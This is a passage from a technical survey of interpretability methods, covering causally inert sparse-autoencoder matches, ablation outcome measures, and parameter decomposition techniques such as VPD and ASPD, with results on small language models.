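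For GPT-2, Bal wrote prompts for 83 concepts and estimated a direction for each. Only seven directions matched an atom, even with the matching threshold lowered to 0.5. One of the seven matches was inert, which is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to almost 60%.

The near-perfect inert matches come from antipodal pairs, which are pairs of features that point in opposite directions along the same line. A network short of space can represent one feature as +d and another as −d with little interference if they rarely occur together. The good SAE learned one atom along d for each pair, and that atom matches both features because the matching ignores sign. But the encoder sets negative strengths to zero, so the atom is active for the +d feature and never for the −d feature. Better training brings the atom closer to the shared line but does not make it active for the −d feature.

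Bal distinguishes read-inert matches, where the atom stays off when the feature is present, from write-inert matches, where forcing the atom does not produce the feature. The −d features were read-inert but not write-inert, so someone monitoring the atom would miss the feature completely but could still use the atom to produce it. All five antipodal matches across the two SAEs followed this pattern. In one case, giving the atom a negative strength raised the corresponding output 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average.

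The atom is inert here, but the model's own direction may not be. The toy network represents the −d feature well, and its output layer reads −d to reconstruct the feature. Bal tested only one atom per feature, so another atom, or several together, may also respond to it. The counts therefore measure how misleading a dictionary can be about individual features, not how much of the network's structure is unused.

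Forcing can give a false positive by changing the output through a direction the network never uses. In the two-number example, setting b to 1 changes the output to 1, although b is zero on every input. Since a successful forcing test shows only that a direction can affect the output, we need replacement tests on ordinary inputs to learn whether it normally does.

### Which change should the test measure?

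Whether a structure counts as used also depends on the outcome we measure. The GPT-2 patch that removed 46.7% of the score gap changed only 4.2% of the answers. Wu and colleagues note that lowering a probability from 50.5% to 50.25% roughly halves the model's preference when measured in scores but doesn't change its answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that counting answers can miss differences in the size of an effect. If copying the whole activation already gives the desired answer every time, the count cannot show that a learned direction shifts the scores further toward that answer.

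Both measures depend on token predictions. We can avoid this by measuring how much a change disturbs the model's later activations, but then we have to choose a measure of distance and a threshold for what counts as an effect.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether models respond differently to feature directions than to other directions. They rotated an early activation towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured the distance between the original and altered activations at the second-to-last layer. This distance stays small for small rotations and then rises. They recorded the rotation at which the distance crossed a threshold, for single directions and for mixtures of two.

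Let s₁ and s₂ be the sizes of the change needed along each direction alone. They fitted an exponent p so that a change with components x₁ and x₂ reaches the threshold when

|x₁/s₁|ᵖ + |x₂/s₂|ᵖ = 1.

If p = 2 and the two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture needs a change of the same size as either direction alone, so neither direction is special. If p is larger, the mixture needs a larger change. According to the paper, a model that represents more features than it has dimensions should have p above 2, because it must respond to real features while suppressing interference between them.

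| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p |
|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts, such as "he" and "she" | 2.42 |
| The most active SAE features | 2.28 |
| Directions trained to disturb later activations the most | 2.21 |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.05 |
| Directions of greatest variance | 2.03 |
| Random directions | 2.03 |

The result for matched prompts held in five other models. The value of p differs from 2 consistently but modestly; at p = 2.4, an even mixture needs a change only about 6% larger than a single direction does. In a toy network with known features, the true directions gave p values of 3 to 3.4, and p fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the features. The lower values in language models may therefore mean that the candidate directions are only roughly right.

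Directions differed in sensitivity by a factor of up to about 70, so some could not reach a single fixed threshold that others crossed easily. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore set the threshold for each pair of directions at half the smaller of their two maximum responses. For the matched-prompt directions, p stayed above 2 when they halved or doubled this threshold, and when they replaced distance with the angle between activations or the KL divergence of the output probabilities.

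The choice of baseline also matters, as it did for SAE reconstruction errors. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) measured responses by KL divergence and compared them with an improved baseline. Directions from sparser SAEs affected the output more, but directions from SAEs trained to preserve the output did not affect it more than directions from ordinary SAEs. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that GPT-2 was more sensitive to changes towards artificial activations built from SAE features than to changes towards randomly sampled activations.

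A response in later activations is still weak evidence of use, because the residual stream carries a change forward whether or not any layer reads it. A high exponent p also does not show that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for the directions with the highest p and found ones that did not otherwise behave like features.

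## Does describing the weights instead of the activations help?

A dictionary trained on activations has to describe everything in them, including by-products that no later layer uses. Describing the weights avoids much of this, because a weight matrix uses only some of the directions in the activation it receives. Suppose the toy layer's twenty values feed into a matrix that passes on only the flip that matters. The matrix's other columns are zero, so a description of it doesn't include the ten copied flips. In the example of the ten neurons that compute x², the next layer's weights likewise leave out the nine unused directions. The network that computes x³ from the same activations has different weights, so it gets a different description.

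A weight matrix in a real network responds to most directions it receives, but probably only a few of those responses matter for any one input. Parameter decomposition therefore looks for the shortest description of the weights the network needs on each input.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They used the MDL principle to motivate three requirements: the components should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on each input, and each should be simple, as measured by its rank (the number of independent directions it acts on). APD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, but it took a lot of computation because each component was as large as the whole network. Later in 2025, stochastic parameter decomposition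 (SPD) switched to rank-one pieces of single matrices and tested which ones the network needed by removing random amounts of the rest. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied SPD to the smallest GPT-2 on two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and the other about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 active pieces, and suppressing those tied to one athlete's name made the model much less likely to name his sport, with little effect on the other sentence. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in April 2026, adds a search for the most damaging removals. They used it to decompose an entire small language model.

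### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ,

where each term u_c v_cᵀ is a parameter subcomponent. For an activation x, the subcomponent computes the dot product of v_c and x, then adds that multiple of u_c to the matrix's output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns. Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. VPD treats it as unimportant on every input, and one of the training losses keeps it small.

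A second network, also a transformer, takes the model's activations from all layers and gives every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at each position in the text. A subcomponent with g = 1 must stay intact, while removing any fraction of one with g = 0 should leave the output unchanged. To train this network and the subcomponents together, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a number between g and 1, runs the model with the altered weights, and measures the KL divergence between the new output probabilities and the original ones. Some of these multipliers are random, and an optimiser chooses others adversarially, to make the divergence as large as possible.

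Two penalties keep the description short. The first adds up gᵖ over all subcomponents and positions. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the sum gradually comes closer to a count of the important subcomponents. The second is proportional to

Σ s_c log₂(1 + s_c),

where s_c is the sum of gᵖ for one subcomponent over the whole batch of text, or roughly the number of positions where it is important.

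The second penalty discourages using one rank-one matrix for two unrelated jobs. Suppose a subcomponent does one job at 50 positions and another job at 50 different positions. Splitting it into one subcomponent per job does not change the first penalty, because the total number of uses is still 100. But the second penalty falls from 100 × log₂ 101, or 666, to 2 × 50 × log₂ 51, or 567.

Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula mostly by trial and error, but they also give a coding argument for it. Storing a subcomponent with finite precision introduces a small error, which does harm wherever the subcomponent is important. If the harm grows with the square of the error, a subcomponent used four times as often needs one more bit per number to keep the total harm the same. The bits needed per number therefore grow with the logarithm of how often the model uses the subcomponent. Describing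 the subcomponent at every position where the model uses it then takes a number of bits that grows like s_c log₂ s_c.

### A lookup table with short descriptions

Bushnaq and colleagues show with a counterexample that keeping the description short for each input is not enough. For every input x in the training data, they invent a set of weights θ_x that gives the right output on x, and mark it as important only on x. They then add one last component, equal to the original weights minus the sum of all the others, and mark it as never important. The components add up to the original weights, only one of them is important on each input, and the outputs are exactly right. But this decomposition is a lookup table that we could build without looking inside the network, and we would learn nothing from it about new inputs.

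The GPT-2 dictionary that stored every activation had a similar problem, and counting the bits needed to send the dictionary ruled it out. VPD's penalties don't count those bits. Instead, VPD requires the output to stay about the same no matter which of the unimportant components are removed. The lookup table fails this requirement because leaving in the components for a few other inputs would add unrelated weights to θ_x and ruin the output.

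The same requirement lets us combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents explains the output on one input and a second set explains it on another, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

Without this requirement, a description can look much shorter than it should. Bushnaq and colleagues' model predicts a closing angle bracket after the text "< u , v". They found 14 subcomponents that could make this prediction with all the others removed, but the prediction failed completely when an adversary chose how much of each other subcomponent to leave in. For the similar prediction after "< u", a set chosen to withstand such an adversary had 162 subcomponents.

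But the test would be too strict if the adversary had no limits. Suppose that 1,000 circuits are inactive on an input, but each still adds a little noise to the output, equally likely to be positive or negative. Most of the noise cancels, leaving a total of about 32 times one circuit's noise. An adversary that removed all the negative contributions would leave about 500 times one circuit's noise. To prevent this, in the main evaluation the adversary must use the same multipliers on every sequence in a batch.

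### Grouping subcomponents by description length

A mechanism may involve several matrices, whereas a subcomponent belongs to only one. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also give a method for grouping subcomponents, which minimises

L = Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ).

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of positions at which at least one member of group i is important, and rᵢ is the group's total rank. The first term counts the bits needed to name the group each time the model uses it. The second represents the length of the group's contents, for a reader who has to examine them again at each position, and α sets how much this length matters. The formula omits the bits needed to send the whole set of groups once, on the assumption that there is plenty of data.

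For example, suppose there are 1,000 groups, so that a name takes about 10 bits, and α is 1. Two subcomponents are each important at 100 positions. If they are kept separate, their total description length is 200 × 11, or 2,200. If they are important together at 90 of those positions, a merged group is active at 110 positions and its description length is 110 × 12, or 1,320, so they should be merged. If they coincide at only 10 positions, the merged group's description length is 190 × 12, or 2,280, so they should stay separate.

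The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups, usually choosing one of the few pairs that would reduce the description length most. The final groups depend on α, which Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune carefully. The method also considers only subcomponents that are important at the same position, so it can miss a mechanism whose parts act on different tokens. The researchers rarely used the groups in their analysis because they could usually interpret the subcomponents individually.

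### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with four layers and 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. VPD had room for 38,912 subcomponents but used 9,972, of which an average of 205 were important at each position. Specifying which 205 takes about 1,440 bits if their order doesn't matter. The 9,972 subcomponents contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. The whole set may therefore be no shorter than the weights it replaces, but we have less to examine when explaining one prediction.

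The table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts of the decomposition. The last column shows what share of the original training run the intact model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Weights used | Loss in nats | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important subcomponents and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
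| Only subcomponents with importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |

Keeping only the important subcomponents raises the loss by 0.23 nats. The intact model reached that higher loss after about an eighth of its training, so the short description may leave out much of what the model learned later.

VPD was compared with transcoders, sparse dictionaries that predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. Replacing all four feed-forward blocks with VPD's subcomponents increased the loss less than replacing them with transcoders that had the same number of active parts. That comparison favours VPD, because VPD trains on the model's output while transcoders usually train to match each block's output. Transcoders trained on the model's output raised the loss by as little as 0.18 nats, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD, but only when each transcoder received the original model's activations.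 When each received the slightly wrong activations produced by the transcoders before it, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5 nats. VPD's results hardly changed between these tests, which suggests that its subcomponents are closer to what the blocks compute than the transcoders are.

VPD also avoided the feature splitting that affects sparse dictionaries. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed VPD between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents, and it always used between 6,500 and 7,000 by the stricter count in that test. The number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. When they compared two transcoder dictionaries, 57% of the features in the smaller one had more than one close match in the larger. The figure was 2.7% for the smallest and largest VPD runs.

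Although the number of subcomponents is stable, VPD does not find the same ones each time. Between runs from different random starting points, the closest matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for the u vectors and 0.52 for the v vectors, compared with about 0.13 for untrained subcomponents and 0.81 for ordinary per-layer transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that one network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a subcomponent's importance depends partly on the decomposition it belongs to.

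The weakest result is on the adversarial test, where the KL divergence from the original output rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of the adversary's search to 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8 nats, so after 320 steps the altered model is much worse than uniform guessing. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a great deal. No one knows how much robustness a decomposition needs. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that it should at least withstand the removals people are likely to make in practice, and they expect that improved methods could do substantially better.

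They also edited the model through one subcomponent that was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)". Changing its u vector made the model much more likely to produce a surprised face, ":o". Ordinary fine-tuning with 947 examples did this with fewer side effects. They say they picked a favourable case, but the edit still shows that the subcomponent can control a specific behaviour.

### Predictions return through the loss

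VPD handles causally inert structure better than a dictionary does, because a subcomponent that never affects the output need not count as important. But it does this by defining importance as whatever preserves the output probabilities. Description length is only used to choose among decompositions that preserve the output well enough, so VPD still measures a subcomponent's importance by its effect on predictions.

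VPD avoids some of the problems with average next-token loss. It judges importance separately at every position, so both the penalty for keeping a subcomponent and the damage from removing it arise only where the subcomponent matters. Rare mechanisms are therefore not at a disadvantage in principle, although the training data may include too few examples of a very rare one for VPD to find it. VPD also takes into account the output at later positions, so it includes delayed effects within the same passage.

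VPD also handles redundancy better than single ablations do. Removing a main mechanism together with its backup damages the output, so VPD cannot mark both as unimportant. But it could still mark the backup as important and the main mechanism as unimportant if the backup has the shorter description, because keeping either one preserves the output.

A more basic problem is that a short description of the weights need not be a short description of the computation. In the ten-neuron example, the second layer is a single rank-one matrix whether its weights give x², x³ or an irregular zigzag. The number of subcomponents is the same for all three functions, because the count doesn't include how the neurons' nonlinear steps transform their inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say there is no principled, general way to measure how simple a subcomponent's computation is. Their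 case studies trace how strongly subcomponents influence one another, but do not give the functions that connect them.

### Connecting weights to features of the activations

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) combines descriptions of the weights and the activations. Its method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), pairs each rank-one piece of a matrix with one feature of the activations, and the piece is active only when its feature is. Training optimizes the features to reconstruct the activation and the pieces to reconstruct the matrix's output, Wx. Training does not use the model's final output, which may be a weak guide to what a matrix deep inside a large network should do.

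A comparison of ASPD with VPD used one matrix from each of three models. In one test, a language model had to pick the odd one out of five examples, four on which a piece was active and one from a different piece. Random guessing scores 0.20.

| Model | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-2 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 |

They also removed the pieces with the strongest effect on a chosen feature and measured how well the change was confined to that feature. In Qwen-3-8B, ASPD's edits were 6.7 times as selective as removing random pieces, while VPD's were no more selective than random removal. They defined the features using a separately trained SAE, so the targets did not depend on ASPD.

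These results raise serious doubts about how well VPD works on larger models. They do not show that ASPD better identifies what a model uses, because the tests measure how readable and selective the pieces are. Cao and colleagues also left out VPD's requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination. ASPD's objective also includes some inert structure. Reconstructing Wx leaves out whatever the matrix W does not respond to, but includes any output of W that no later layer uses. Reconstructing the whole activation also includes what W does not respond to, including the ten copied flips.

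Other methods depend even less on the model's behaviour. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) splits each matrix into units with few input and output connections, and one version needs no data at all. The method works on models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. Without data, however, a method cannot identify which of the weights' possible responses occur on real text.

### How precisely do the weights need to be stored?

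VPD's frequency penalty rests on the idea that important weights need more bits of precision. An older line of research, which goes back to Hinton and van Camp in 1993, applies this idea to the network as a whole. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, define the information in the weights by minimising

E_Q[loss] + β KL(Q‖P).

P is a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data, and Q is one chosen afterwards, usually the trained weights plus noise. The first term is the average training loss with weights drawn from Q, and the KL divergence is the number of bits needed to describe Q given P. If a weight has no effect on the loss, Q can equal P for that weight, which takes no bits. If small changes to a weight raise the loss a lot, Q has to be narrow for that weight, which takes more bits.

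Suppose P is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a trained weight equals 1. If the loss tolerates noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight holds 3.3 bits. If it tolerates only 0.01, the weight holds 6.6 bits. But if P had a standard deviation of 10, the first figure would be 5.9 bits. Achille and colleagues accept that the figure depends on P, and compare the choice of code to a choice of unit. They care about how the number of bits changes as β varies. They also prove that the trade-off for the weights bounds an information bottleneck for the activations, but not the reverse, so a network that stores little in its weights has to ignore some irrelevant variation in its inputs.

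The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the required precision grows as the tolerated increase in loss, ε, shrinks. The volume of the region around the trained weights where the loss rises by less than ε shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε approaches zero, so specifying a point in that region takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits. For example, if a network has two weights and the loss rises with the square of each, λ is 1, and dividing ε by four adds two bits. If the loss ignores one of the weights, λ is ½, and the same change adds only one bit.

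Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that for redundant models, including neural networks that meet certain technical conditions, a two-part code exists whose excess length grows like λ log n, where n is the number of data points. In a model with d parameters and no redundancy, λ is d/2, so the result generalises the (K/2) log₂ N bits that Bialek and colleagues found for a process with K unknown parameters.

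Urdshals and colleagues then tested whether λ predicts how far real models can be compressed. They took Pythia models saved at different points in training, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5 nats. Over much of training, the precision needed to stay within that limit rose linearly with the estimated λ (R² of at least 0.98). Both quantities tend to rise during training, so some of this agreement would appear even if they were otherwise unrelated. A rise of 0.5 nats is also large, more than twice the difference in loss between the 1.4-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models, although smaller tolerances gave similar curves.

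The estimates of λ are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which is much too low to take literally. Even at a tolerance of a thousandth of a nat, λ log₂(1/ε) would come to only a few thousand bits for an entire language model. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the values are unrealistic and depend on the estimator's settings, so they compare only versions of the same model, measured with the same settings.

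Both measures give one total for the whole network, so they do not identify which structure the bits describe. Both also define their loss tolerance on a particular dataset, and Urdshals and colleagues point out that the choice of dataset determines which abilities a compressed model has to keep. Much of a language model's capacity may go to memorised text. Preserving that text takes many bits if the loss is measured on the training data, but it may be irrelevant to the ability being studied.
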